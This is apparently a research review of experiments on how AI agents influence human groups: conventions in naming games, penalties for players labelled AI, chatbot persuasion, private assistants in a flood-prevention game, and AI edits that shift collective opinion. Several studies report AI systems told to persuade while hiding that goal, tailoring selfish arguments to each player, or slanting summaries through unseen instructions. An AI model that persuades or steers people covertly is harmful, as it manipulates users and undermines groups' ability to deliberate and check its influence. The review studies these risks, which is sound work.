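With eight agents, the score for words was 0.607. This implies that while the surviving words were new, an average agent used them about one and a half times as often as an average person did. The eight agents' combined share of those early uses was therefore roughly 44%, which differs from the score because of the adjustment. The ratio of 0.60 implies a score of about 0.36 for ideas, so the people contributed more than their share of these. With eighteen agents, the score for ideas reached its maximum of 1, meaning no person had used any of the lasting ideas while they were new.

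The ratio is easy to misread because it can rise either when agents contribute more ideas or when they contribute fewer words. It can exceed 1 even when people supply most of the ideas and most of the words.

### Persistence against adoption

An agent can influence the result by keeping its own description (persistence) or give up influence by taking on its partner's (adoption). Early in the game, people adopted their partners' descriptions more than agents did. Both became more persistent as the game went on, but people changed more because the agents had been comparatively steady from the start. This steadiness and the agents' similar starting points gave people a fixed target to move towards.

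To test whether persistence matters, Chen and colleagues ran two more sessions with eight agents and sixteen people. In one, they told the agents to keep their wording, structure and key words as constant as possible, and to avoid a partner's expressions unless they fitted the agent's own interpretation. In the other, they told them to watch what the partner wrote and imitate it.

Agents told to persist raised the ratio from 0.60 to 1.30, but final agreement fell by 9.6%, to the lowest level of all eight sessions. They apparently gained influence over the ideas that lasted while making it harder for the group to converge. In DeGroot's model, people would have converged on the agents' description and agreement would have risen. Friedkin and Johnsen's model predicts lasting disagreement when people also hold on to their first views, although 40 rounds may have been too few for the group to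 agree. Agents told to adopt had less influence on ideas, with a ratio of 0.34, and did not reliably change how much the group agreed.

In a third session, the agents ran on a smaller version of the model (7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion) and disrupted the group much less. Final agreement was 0.73, and the ratio fell to 0.46. Chen and colleagues explain that the smaller model couldn't keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, so people had no fixed target and converged among themselves. If that is right, today's much stronger models may have more influence in such a game than the ones they tested. Each of these comparisons again used one group per condition.

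The players' questionnaire answers suggest that some went along without being convinced. Players agreed less with the final description in the session with eighteen agents than in the session with three, though the eighteen-agent session had only six people to ask. Across all shares of AI agents, players were more willing to adopt a partner's sentence if it was close to the group's average, and less willing if they thought the partner was an AI. All the players were from Chinese universities and wrote in English, presumably a second language for most of them, which may have made them more inclined to copy the agents' fluent sentences.

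*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with many more independent groups that supports part of this account. Partners took turns describing tangrams for each other to pick out of a grid. Over five rounds with the same ten figures, accuracy rose from 81% to 93% in pairs of people and from 56% to 99% in pairs of GPT-5 agents. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%. People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, while the agents relied heavily on geometry, as in Chen and colleagues' game.

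GPT-5's persistence was part of the trouble. Other speakers reused more of a description's words if it had worked the last time, but GPT-5 did not reliably do so with a human partner. When Jones and colleagues told it to use short comparisons, as people do, its descriptions became as short as people's and accuracy improved somewhat, but mixed pairs still did worse than pairs of people. The disruption in the middle of Chen and colleagues' range is therefore probably real, even if its exact size and the share at which it begins are not.

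### How large must a committed minority be?

Players in Chen and colleagues' game started without a convention, whereas an AI that joins an existing group usually has to overturn one. Sociologists call members who always promote the same alternative a committed minority. Experiments with people suggest that such a minority can overturn an established convention once it is large enough.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Random pairs named a pictured face, earning money if they typed the same name and losing money otherwise. Once a whole group had settled on one name, confederates began to use another every time. In the five groups where confederates made up at most 21% of members, the new name failed, and on average only 6% of the other people were using it at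 the end. In the five where they made up at least 25%, most of the others adopted it. One of these successful groups had only one more confederate than a group where the new name failed.

Persistent members can change the group's choice without persuading anyone, because people who want to match their next partner use the name they have met most often recently. In this experiment, they seemed to remember about a dozen encounters. Once enough of those encounters involve the new name, a few people switch, which makes the new name more common for everyone else. Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold isn't universal and should vary with the setting.

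In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a game in which AI agents had to match each other's choice of a letter. The share of committed agents needed to overturn an established letter ranged from 2%, about one agent in a population of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. One population of Llama-3.1 agents abandoned its established letter without any committed agents.

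Some letters were easier for the group to settle on than others, but this did not show in the agents' first choices. Llama-3.1 agents with no experience of the game had no detectable preference, choosing M 51% of the time and Q 49%. By their third interaction, after reacting to matches and mismatches, they chose M 56% of the time, and the preference grew with later interactions. A developer who tested one agent alone for bias would have found none. Ashery and colleagues note that their conventions were single letters and that other norms, such as those about gender or race, remain to be tested.

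These thresholds don't carry over even to Chen and colleagues' game, where eight persistent agents among 24 players, a third of the group and well above 25%, produced disagreement rather than a takeover. People in that game could earn something without giving up their own wording, because descriptions can be partly similar, whereas names either match or don't. Applying the thresholds to a committee would be even less sound. One AI among five people is 17% of the group, and adding a second AI would raise the share to 29%, so the difference between 17% and 25% means little.

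### Would the same happen with a contested rule?

In all these games, people gain by matching and have no reason to care which name or description wins, but the members of the housing cooperative do care, because each sharing rule gives some projects more money than others. Unequal payoffs change when people should switch. Someone who earns the same from matching on either name should switch when more than half of their partners use the new one. If matching on the old name pays twice as much, they should switch only when more than two thirds do. Centola and colleagues modelled people biased towards the established convention and found that a committed minority would need to be only slightly larger than without that bias. But the bias in their model represents attachment to a habit, and the money at stake in a rule could create much stronger resistance.

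Committees also end disagreements differently from naming games. In a naming game, players who refuse to switch lose money each time they meet a committed member. A committee that decides by majority can outvote its AI, and members who prefer equal shares lose nothing by disagreeing with it. Persistence is much more powerful if the committee needs unanimity and the AI has a vote. The people must then accept the AI's terms or go without a rule, which would leave them, but not the AI, worse off.

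Repetition also works differently on a committee. In Centola and colleagues' groups, people met the new name in a series of anonymous encounters that could have been with many different partners. Committee members can see that one AI is making the same argument for the fifth time, and they may discount it or become annoyed, as people can with a stubborn colleague. Several agents running on the same model could recreate the impression of wide support, particularly in a large online consultation where nobody knows who is who.

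The results on naming and wording probably apply best to the parts of a rule that nobody is arguing about yet. The committee might debate for an hour whether to allocate money by need, reject the AI's view, and still adopt its definition of need because it was the only one proposed and the AI used it consistently. Suppose the definition is "documented low income". Nobody objects because the phrase seems to be a matter of wording, but the following year a project for disabled residents with average incomes does not qualify. Comparing the final text with earlier drafts could show where the definition came from.

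## Does it matter whether the AI is presented as a machine, a person or someone's delegate?

Players in the tangram game had to guess whether their partner was an AI, and those who thought so were less willing to adopt the partner's description. On a committee, someone usually decides whether to tell members that a newcomer is an AI, or that it is an AI acting for an absent colleague. If members are told nothing, many will take it for a person. The label matters more for some kinds of influence than for others. In experiments, people gave less money to partners labelled AI, even when those partners supposedly represented a human, but a label alone barely changed how persuasive people found an AI's arguments.

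### Bargaining with players labelled AI

People may treat an AI differently because of its label or because of how it behaves. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) isolated the effect of the label by using only human players. The 2,234 participants in the United States bargained in groups of three, and the screen labelled each opponent as human or AI. Nobody saw their own label.

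In each of ten rounds, the three players divided 12 points. Any two could agree on a division without the third, who got nothing unless they joined as well. Players made and accepted proposals by choosing cells on a grid and could not talk. The value of a point fell steadily from 25.5p at the start of a round to nothing after two minutes. The table shows the results in groups that contained both labels.

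| Outcome | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff per round | 87.9p | 72.5p |
| Rounds included in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average payoff when included | 99.6p | 87.3p |
| Opening offer from a human-labelled player facing one opponent of each kind | 3.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Opening offer from an AI-labelled player facing one opponent of each kind | 3.2 points | 2.6 points |

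Players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled human. The gap was 22p when two of the three players had the human label and 12p when two had the AI label, and it did not reliably shrink over the ten rounds. Players may have expected an AI to settle for less or thought it deserved less. Either belief would produce low opening offers, and the experiment can't separate them.

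### Left out or given less

A player can earn less by missing agreements or by getting a smaller share of them. Players labelled AI missed agreements in an extra 4.7% of rounds. An agreement was worth about 93p to a player on average, so this cost them about 4.4p per round. When they were included in an agreement, they received 12.3p less. Players were included in about 86% of rounds, so this cost them about 10.6p per round. Smaller shares therefore account for 71% of the 15p gap in earnings per round, and missed agreements account for 29%.

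This split describes the results but doesn't identify two separate causes, because whether a player was included depended partly on what they would accept. A player who takes 2 points counts as included on bad terms, while one who holds out for 4 and gets nothing counts as excluded. The pattern can also differ between groups of people. Godazgar and colleagues cite earlier experiments with the same bargaining structure in which women earned less than men, mostly because other players left them out.

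Players labelled AI earned about 12p less even in agreements that included all three players, which made up more than half of all agreements. Once two players had agreed on a division, the third had up to ten seconds to join. The last to join received 2.6 points fewer on average than the first. Players labelled AI were not reliably more likely to join last, but they received about half a point less even after accounting for the order of joining.

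Unanimous agreement in the housing cooperative could hide the same inequality. A member whose AI delegate has little standing may support a rule that gives their project a small share, because the others could otherwise adopt one that gives it nothing.

### An AI that acts for someone

People may see no harm in giving less to an autonomous program, but giving less to a delegate takes money from a person. Godazgar and colleagues told about half of their participants that the group might include independent AI agents, and told the rest that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. They expected a smaller penalty for delegates, but the penalties barely differed, at 16.0p for supposed agents and 14.8p for supposed delegates.

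A small difference in a sample does not prove that the two descriptions have the same effect, so the researchers also tested whether the data ruled out a difference large enough to matter (an equivalence test). They set the limit at 0.2 standard deviations of players' average payoffs, or 7.1p. The 90% confidence interval for the effect of the delegate description ran from a 7.2p reduction in the gap to a 5.7p increase. This was just past the limit, so the test narrowly failed to show equivalence (p = 0.051).

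The result depends on which standard deviation defines the limit. Payoffs vary more between single rounds than between players' averages, so using the variation between rounds raises the limit to 11.8p, and the test passes easily. But both limits are large compared with a gap of 15p. With either one, the data are compatible with a delegate description that removes nearly half of the penalty, though they give no good evidence that it removes any.

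An experiment with real delegation supports the view that people are treated worse when an AI represents them. In the main part of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five two-player games in which ChatGPT could decide for one player, who kept the earnings. When people knew that ChatGPT was deciding for their partner, 62% trusted the partner with money, compared with 74% when the partner decided personally. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, fell from 56% to 49%.

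These participants made one choice for a human decision and another for an AI decision, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. In some conditions, ChatGPT followed the user's answers to seven questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and partners knew this. The partners' choices still left the user about as badly off as when ChatGPT was not tailored to the user.

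### When nobody can see who gave what

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found no such penalty in a different game. Its 236 participants played in groups of three people and one programmed player, which the researchers labelled either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, everyone received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among the four players. Putting in 10 tokens therefore returned 3.75 to each player, so every contribution benefited the group but left the contributor worse off. After each round, players saw only the group's total.

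Contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to 30 to 40, as usually happens in this game. People contributed more if they or the others had contributed more in the previous round. The label made almost no difference: average contributions were 0.4 tokens lower with a player labelled AI, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.8 tokens lower to 3.0 higher. That interval falls within the 5 tokens either way that the researchers counted as equivalent, although they had not registered this test in advance. The analysis also treated participants as independent, even though they played in about 80 groups and reacted to one another, so the true interval may be wider.

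The programmed player's behavior also made no detectable difference. In some groups it always gave all 100 tokens, in others it gave nothing, and in the rest it matched the group's previous average. If people could not pick out a member who never contributed, we would not expect them to react much to that member's label. Mutzner and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to groups where individual contributions are hidden.

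Sample size probably doesn't explain why the two experiments disagree. The payoff gap in the bargaining game was 0.44 standard deviations, and the 5-token limit in the contribution game was about 0.24 standard deviations. A label effect as large as the one in bargaining should therefore have shown up in the contribution game.

The structure of the games is a better explanation. A bargainer can offer less to the opponent labelled AI than to the one labelled human, but a contributor can't single anyone out, because withholding 10 tokens costs each of the other three players 3.75, and two of them are people. The bargainers were also dividing a fixed number of points, so a smaller share for one player left more for the others, while contributors were deciding how much to create together.

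Mutzner and colleagues also suggest that a human majority protects an AI member from worse treatment. The bargaining results count against this as a general rule, because the gap there was larger when most players had the human label. Showing individual contributions in the public goods game would test more directly whether visibility is what matters.

The cooperative's choice of a sharing rule is more like bargaining. Members can see who proposed each rule, and a majority can adopt one that disadvantages a particular project.

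### Learning what the AI is like

A label can also help an AI that behaves better than people expect. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues gave one player 10 points to keep or entrust to one of two candidates. Entrusted points tripled, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 to return. Candidates that were bots running on GPT-4o returned about 19 points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for human candidates.

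When the bots carried no label, players chose them no more often than they chose people. By the last round of the first experiment, players expected nearly 14 points from human candidates who returned about 10, apparently because they were giving people credit for the bots' generosity. When the screen identified the bots, players at first preferred people, choosing them in 59% of investments over the first two rounds, but this fell to 42% over the last five rounds as players learned that the bots returned more. Each condition had only 15 groups, and both percentages only just differ reliably from 50%. However, *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), a fuller account by the same team with 975 participants in three experiments, reports the same reversal.

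The bargaining gap may have persisted because players had nothing comparable to learn. The opponents labelled AI were actually people, so on average they presumably behaved much like those labelled human.

People may cooperate less with an AI than with a human even when the AI is generous. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment in which 1,152 people played games with AI agents that had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. The games allowed communication. Only the fair agents, which sometimes broke their promises to cooperate, got people to cooperate as much as they did with other humans.

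### Does a label make an AI less persuasive?

An AI member can influence the committee through its arguments even if nobody would give it a good share in a bargain. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels reduce this influence in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the argument to an expert AI or a human policy expert, or named no author.

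Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, with no significant difference between the labels. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Support was an estimated 1 point lower with the AI label than with the human label, and the confidence interval includes a difference of nearly 3 points. Older people, however, responded less to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers chose little-known policies on which few people held firm views, so the results may not apply to a committee whose members have already taken sides.

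In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and to hide that goal. Attitudes moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position when it had no label and 13.1 points when a prominent card and banner identified it as AI. They moved only 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

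At least 98% of participants in every condition recognised that they were talking to an AI, so the label added almost nothing to what they knew. A label may be more informative in a group chat, because Yan and colleagues' participants usually failed to identify their AI teammates. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which an AI was similarly persuasive whether people believed it was a human or a machine. The evidence that identity matters little therefore doesn't come only from cases where people already knew they were talking to an AI.

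People can change what they say about an AI without changing how they respond to it. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that participants reported less trust in a model whose stated national origin made it an outsider, but treated it no differently in conversation. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. One banner labelled the chatbot as AI, and another carried a warning that it might validate users even when they were wrong. The labels changed how users perceived the chatbot but not its influence on them. Neither self-reported trust nor a visible label is therefore a good measure of an AI's influence.

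Telling people that an AI may try to persuade them seems more useful than telling them what it is. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's fuller disclosure made people both less persuaded by the chatbot and more critical of the campaign behind it. If a group discloses its AI's instructions, members may resist good arguments along with bad ones.

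In all these persuasion experiments, each person talked with an AI or read its text alone. In a group, members can dismiss an argument in front of others, as some seniors did when an AI relayed a junior's objections. This suggests that labelling a participant as an AI could weaken its arguments more in a group than in a private chat, but the seniors might have rejected the same objections from a person. To test this, an experiment would have to present the same arguments in different groups, from a member labelled human in some and AI in others, and compare the groups' decisions.

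### Who agrees to take part

A label can affect a decision before the discussion starts by changing who takes part. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany about online deliberation. Each person read six descriptions of tasks, such as summarising arguments, checking facts or choosing a balanced set of participants. The researchers randomly attributed three tasks to AI and three to humans.

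People said they were willing to take part in 47.4% of cases when humans performed the task and 40.0% when AI did. This was a modest effect, a drop of 0.3 points on the original seven-point scale. They expected good deliberation in 56.9% of cases with humans and 47.5% with AI. The survey asked 761 people who had shown little interest in at least one AI-run task to explain why. Of these, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

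The penalty was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who expected it to benefit society. Respondents' views of technology in general made no detectable difference. An assembly that advertises an AI facilitator could therefore attract too few people who distrust AI. This would matter most if the assembly were writing rules about AI, since the facilitator could affect the result by changing who attends, even if it never steered the discussion. The survey can't show how large this effect would be, because respondents judged short descriptions and didn't have to decide whether to attend a real meeting.

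### What disclosure costs and what concealment removes

These results give people who use AI a reason to hide it, since those who disclose it may get a worse deal. In Dvorak and colleagues' games, participants who did not know whether ChatGPT was deciding for their partner treated the partner about as well as they treated a known human, even though they expected others to delegate. Participants also delegated slightly more of their decisions when partners couldn't see that they had done so (41%) than when partners could (38%).

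Other members still have good reasons to want to know which participants are AIs. They may want to discount agreement among accounts that run on the same model, ask who wrote an AI's instructions, or refuse to let it vote. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants ranked comments with no disclosure last by far, below comments openly attributed to AI. Users of a Reddit forum objected when they learned that researchers had covertly posted AI-written arguments there. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are interacting with AI.

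A group could compromise by announcing that some participants may be using AI without saying which ones. Dvorak and colleagues' results suggest that this would protect delegates from worse treatment. But in Jiang and colleagues' second experiment, players also knew that some candidates might be bots, and without individual labels they continued to trust people too much and bots too little. With only a general announcement, members of the cooperative's committee wouldn't know whose instructions to ask about, and they couldn't learn from one meeting to the next whether the AI's claims about the accounts had been reliable.

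## What happens when each member consults or sends an AI of their own?

An AI can influence a committee without taking part in its meetings if members ask a chatbot about the question beforehand. The other members can't respond to advice they haven't heard, and they may not know that several colleagues consulted the same model. Private conversations with AI have changed people's opinions and their contributions to a common pot, usually by small amounts. Small changes matter when they all go in the same direction, because they add up when the group votes.

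### How small shifts change a vote

Suppose each of the five members of the housing committee has a 45% chance of voting for the need rule, and they decide independently. The rule gets a majority 41% of the time. If all five consult the same AI and its advice raises each person's chance to 50%, the rule passes half the time.

The effect is larger in a bigger group. If all 101 residents vote, the same advice raises the rule's chance of passing from about 16% to 50%. On average, five more people vote for it, but the rule usually needs about that many more votes to pass. Advising a single resident would raise its chance by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

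This depends on everyone getting advice that favors the same side. If 51 residents used an AI that raised their chance of voting for the rule by five points and the other 50 used one that lowered it by five, the rule would still pass about 16% of the time. So a barely persuasive model can decide a vote if everyone uses it, while the effects of several persuasive models may cancel out.

### Do different models push the same way?

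Members who use rival AI products may still get similar advice. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans for *DeliberationBench* and asked three quarters of them to discuss a policy topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest talked to a model about travel. The models had no instruction to persuade anyone. People rated proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the chat, which lasted about ten minutes. The study covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and the design of chatbots.

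Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots, though some of that movement is the normal variation in people's answers when they are asked twice. The six models did not differ reliably in how they changed people's views, but with only about 43 people for each combination of model and topic, the study could have missed moderate differences.

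*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) did find differences among seven models in two experiments with a combined sample of 19,145. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues measured how persuasive each model can be, while Hewitt and colleagues measured where an ordinary discussion leads. Hewitt and colleagues' measure matters more for a committee whose members use different products.

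Hewitt and colleagues also asked whether this influence is bad. They used deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers survey questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same survey questions again. Four such polls, held between 2019 and 2023, had covered the same 65 proposals. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI chats, but the travel chats showed no such pattern. Hewitt and colleagues treat this as initial evidence that the models' influence is mostly desirable.

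The comparison is useful because nobody has to agree in advance on which opinions are correct. But the AI and the polls can correlate across 65 proposals and still disagree on any one of them, and a committee choosing a sharing rule cares about only one proposal. The polls aren't a perfect standard either, since their organisers choose the briefing material.

The chats also left the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican practically unchanged, while in the polls it shrank by 0.31 points. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. If they are right, members who each prepare with a chatbot may arrive at the meeting with the same average opinion that a discussion would have produced, but no closer to agreement.

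### Private assistants with a goal

Unlike the models in that study, the private assistants in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) had a side to argue for. The 1,283 participants played 307 games in groups of up to five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and decided how many to contribute towards preventing a flood. If contributions averaged at least 6 per player, everyone kept their remaining tokens. Otherwise, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost them.

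In four of the six conditions, players made an initial choice, chatted privately with an AI for at least 30 seconds and then made a final choice. The AI argued for contributing more in two of these conditions and for contributing less in the other two. In one condition of each pair, it tailored its arguments to how the player had divided money between themselves and a stranger in an earlier questionnaire. The success rates below are calculated from the average number of rounds in which groups reached the target.

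| Condition | Average contribution (tokens) | Rounds in which the group succeeded | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 6.30 | 75% | $0.68 |
| Fixed message urging cooperation | 6.35 | 75% | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 6.62 | 86% | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, tailored | 6.57 | 84% | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 5.62 | 51% | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, tailored | 5.41 | 41% | $0.49 |

In the first round, the cooperative assistants raised contributions and success, and the tailored version raised them most. These effects faded in later rounds even though the conversations continued. The selfish assistants had a larger effect in the first round, and it remained significant in all five rounds. Because the assistants spoke to players in every round, the experiment can't show whether either effect would have lasted after the advice stopped.

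As in the voting example, a small change in each person had a large effect on the group. The tailored selfish AI lowered contributions by less than one token per player but cut the success rate from 75% to 41%. Groups without an AI averaged just above the 6 tokens they needed, so they had little to spare.

One player had given 8 tokens when their group reached 31, and worked out that "7 may still work and leave us at 30", exactly the target for five people. That reasoning was sound if nobody else changed their contribution, but every other player had an assistant recommending the same thing. The selfish assistants presented low contributions as the way to earn more, and players who had them earned bonuses 21% to 28% smaller than players who received no message.

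Møller and colleagues conclude that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation. But the selfish assistants had a larger effect partly because they suggested bigger changes, typically giving two or three tokens less, while the cooperative ones typically suggested giving about one token more. In both cases, average contributions changed by roughly 0.3 tokens for each token suggested. The size of the suggestions doesn't explain why the selfish effect lasted. A failed round may have made players less willing to contribute in the next, since earlier results predicted later contributions.

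The stakes in this game were a few dollars at most, but these effects are probably not confined to small games. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that AI can also change what people do in real politics.

### When does preparation become steering?

A private AI can also help people prepare for a discussion without arguing for a position. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* tested this with 1,173 Americans in groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with an AI that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

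A language model then scored the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their positions and how they treated counterarguments. Groups whose members had talked with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had written alone. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members had disagreed at the start. The same model, Gemma 4, asked the questions and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to ways of arguing that people picked up from it, though the researchers checked its scores against those of another model and against human ratings of 108 messages.

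Preparing with the AI also led some people to revise their opinions earlier. During preparation, 30% of those who talked with it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the group discussion, opinions had moved by about the same amount in all three conditions, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers take this as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer people.

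The direction of movement is better evidence on that question than the amount, because two sets of people can move equally far in opposite directions. The direction did not differ between conditions either. In all of them, people turned somewhat against facial recognition and against work requirements for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. But each condition had only about 130 people for each policy, so it would be hard to detect a five-point change in support, which is enough to triple the need rule's chances among 101 voters.

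A more direct test of steering is to compare groups that consult different models, or the same model with different instructions. By that test, Møller and colleagues' assistants clearly steered their groups. But steering isn't always harmful. An adviser might steer a group by correcting a false figure in the accounts. That kind of help is acceptable because members can bring the figure to the meeting, where others can check it and say why it does or doesn't matter.

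Private persuasion tailored to each member avoids such checks. The selfish assistants had instructions to warn cooperative players that others would exploit their generosity, to tell self-interested players that low contributions were the rational way to maximise profit, and to play down the risk of a flood. The players couldn't talk to one another, so they couldn't discover that the assistants were giving them different reasons for the same conclusion. Members of a committee could compare their conversations with their assistants, but only if they knew they had reason to.

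### When AI rewrites what members say

An AI can influence a discussion without advising anyone if members use it to polish their messages. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models rewrite people's arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics. They instructed the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning, and used classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The main analysis left out rewrites that switched sides, because a writer would probably reject those.

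Even so, the models shifted opinions in a consistent direction on most topics, and this direction was largely the same across models from different companies. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions they shifted opinions towards, and atheism and the death penalty among those they shifted opinions away from.

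Asking a model for its opinion is an unreliable way to predict its edits. The correlation between models' stated opinions and their edits was 0.41, and the models expressed a favourable view of atheism but made people's posts about it less favourable. A committee can learn more by having its writing assistant edit messages for and against each rule, then comparing the edited versions with the originals.

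Tsirtsis and colleagues extended Friedkin and Johnsen's model to work out what such edits do to a group. In their version, people hear one another's opinions only after an AI has edited them. Suppose the committee's average view is that 40% of the fund should go by need, and the AI moves every message a tenth of the way towards 100%. The first round of edits raises the average message by 6 points, to 46%. Members respond to the edited messages, so their next messages start from a higher figure, and the AI edits those too.

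If everyone keeps the same weight k on their first view and members influence one another equally, the group's average view eventually shifts by the size of the first edit multiplied by

(1 − k) / (k + (1 − k)s),

where s is the share of the distance that the AI moves each message, here one tenth.

| Weight on first view | Eventual shift in the average | Group settles at |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 5 points | 45% |
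| One fifth | 17 points | 57% |
| One tenth | 28 points | 68% |

Without the AI, the average would stay at 40%. Whether the discussion magnifies the edits therefore depends on how firmly people hold their first views. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, where 60% of the simulated users had an AI edit their posts about abortion, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average one-off edit, the largest ratio in any setting. The simulated users accepted every edit, whereas a committee member who rereads a draft can restore the original meaning. However, Tsirtsis and colleagues cite experiments in which biased writing assistants changed the opinions people expressed without their noticing.

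AI can also affect how members understand what others write. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature of the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain posts, and applied it to 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's background information supported the writer's side more often when the post opposed abortion rights, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The researchers removed X's four guidelines one at a time and traced the difference to an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. They found no reliable bias without that instruction. One line of instructions that members never see could slant a private summary of the committee's discussion in the same way.

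### Delegates that sound alike

Delegates go further, because the AI decides what to say as well as how to word it. On the public platform that *Habermolt* describes, an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions on its own initiative, write an opinion on the user's behalf and rank proposed joint statements. If the user asks it to join a particular discussion, it first interviews them about the topic.

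Opinions that agents wrote from their notes resembled one another more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic. Their average similarity in meaning was 0.75, compared with 0.65 for opinions that followed an interview, on a scale where 1 is identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes opened with the same words. Agents that users ran themselves presumably used a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as similar. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

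These figures suggest that agents fall back on a model's usual view when their notes contain little about the topic. They don't prove it, because only 33 opinions followed an interview, and the people who completed one may have had more distinctive views to begin with. Similarly worded opinions can also reflect different preferences, so a better test would compare each agent's ranking with the one its user would have given.

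Even a few delegates with the same default could decide a vote. Suppose all 101 residents send delegates, and 91 of these represent their users accurately, each with a 45% chance of supporting the need rule. If the other ten have no information about their users' views and all support the rule by default, its chance of passing rises from 16% to 54%. With twenty such delegates, it rises to 91%.

Users of the platform can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Yet only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A correction also affects only what the agent writes in future, so its earlier opinions on similar questions stand until the user finds and changes each one.

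### Advice, coaching or delegation

People can keep more control if the AI advises them and they act for themselves. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of AI help in a trading game with 243 people in groups of three. Players exchanged coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, so a good trade benefited both sides. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model. An adviser proposed a move that the player could edit or ignore, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made a move that the player could not veto. Players could refuse the help on any turn.

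For future games, 44% of players chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach. But only access to delegates seemed to raise the group's total gains. Groups without AI had achieved 54% of the maximum possible gain in an earlier study, and groups with access to delegates did about 8 percentage points better. Access to advisers or coaches made almost no difference.

The evidence for delegates is weaker than the paper's summary implies. The gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for the three comparisons (p = 0.10). The estimate for these groups, about 62%, was also higher than the 60% that the same AI achieved in simulations when it played every seat, which suggests that chance inflated it. Players had only 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took more than ten of them to reply. This left players less time to consider its advice but did not slow down those who delegated.

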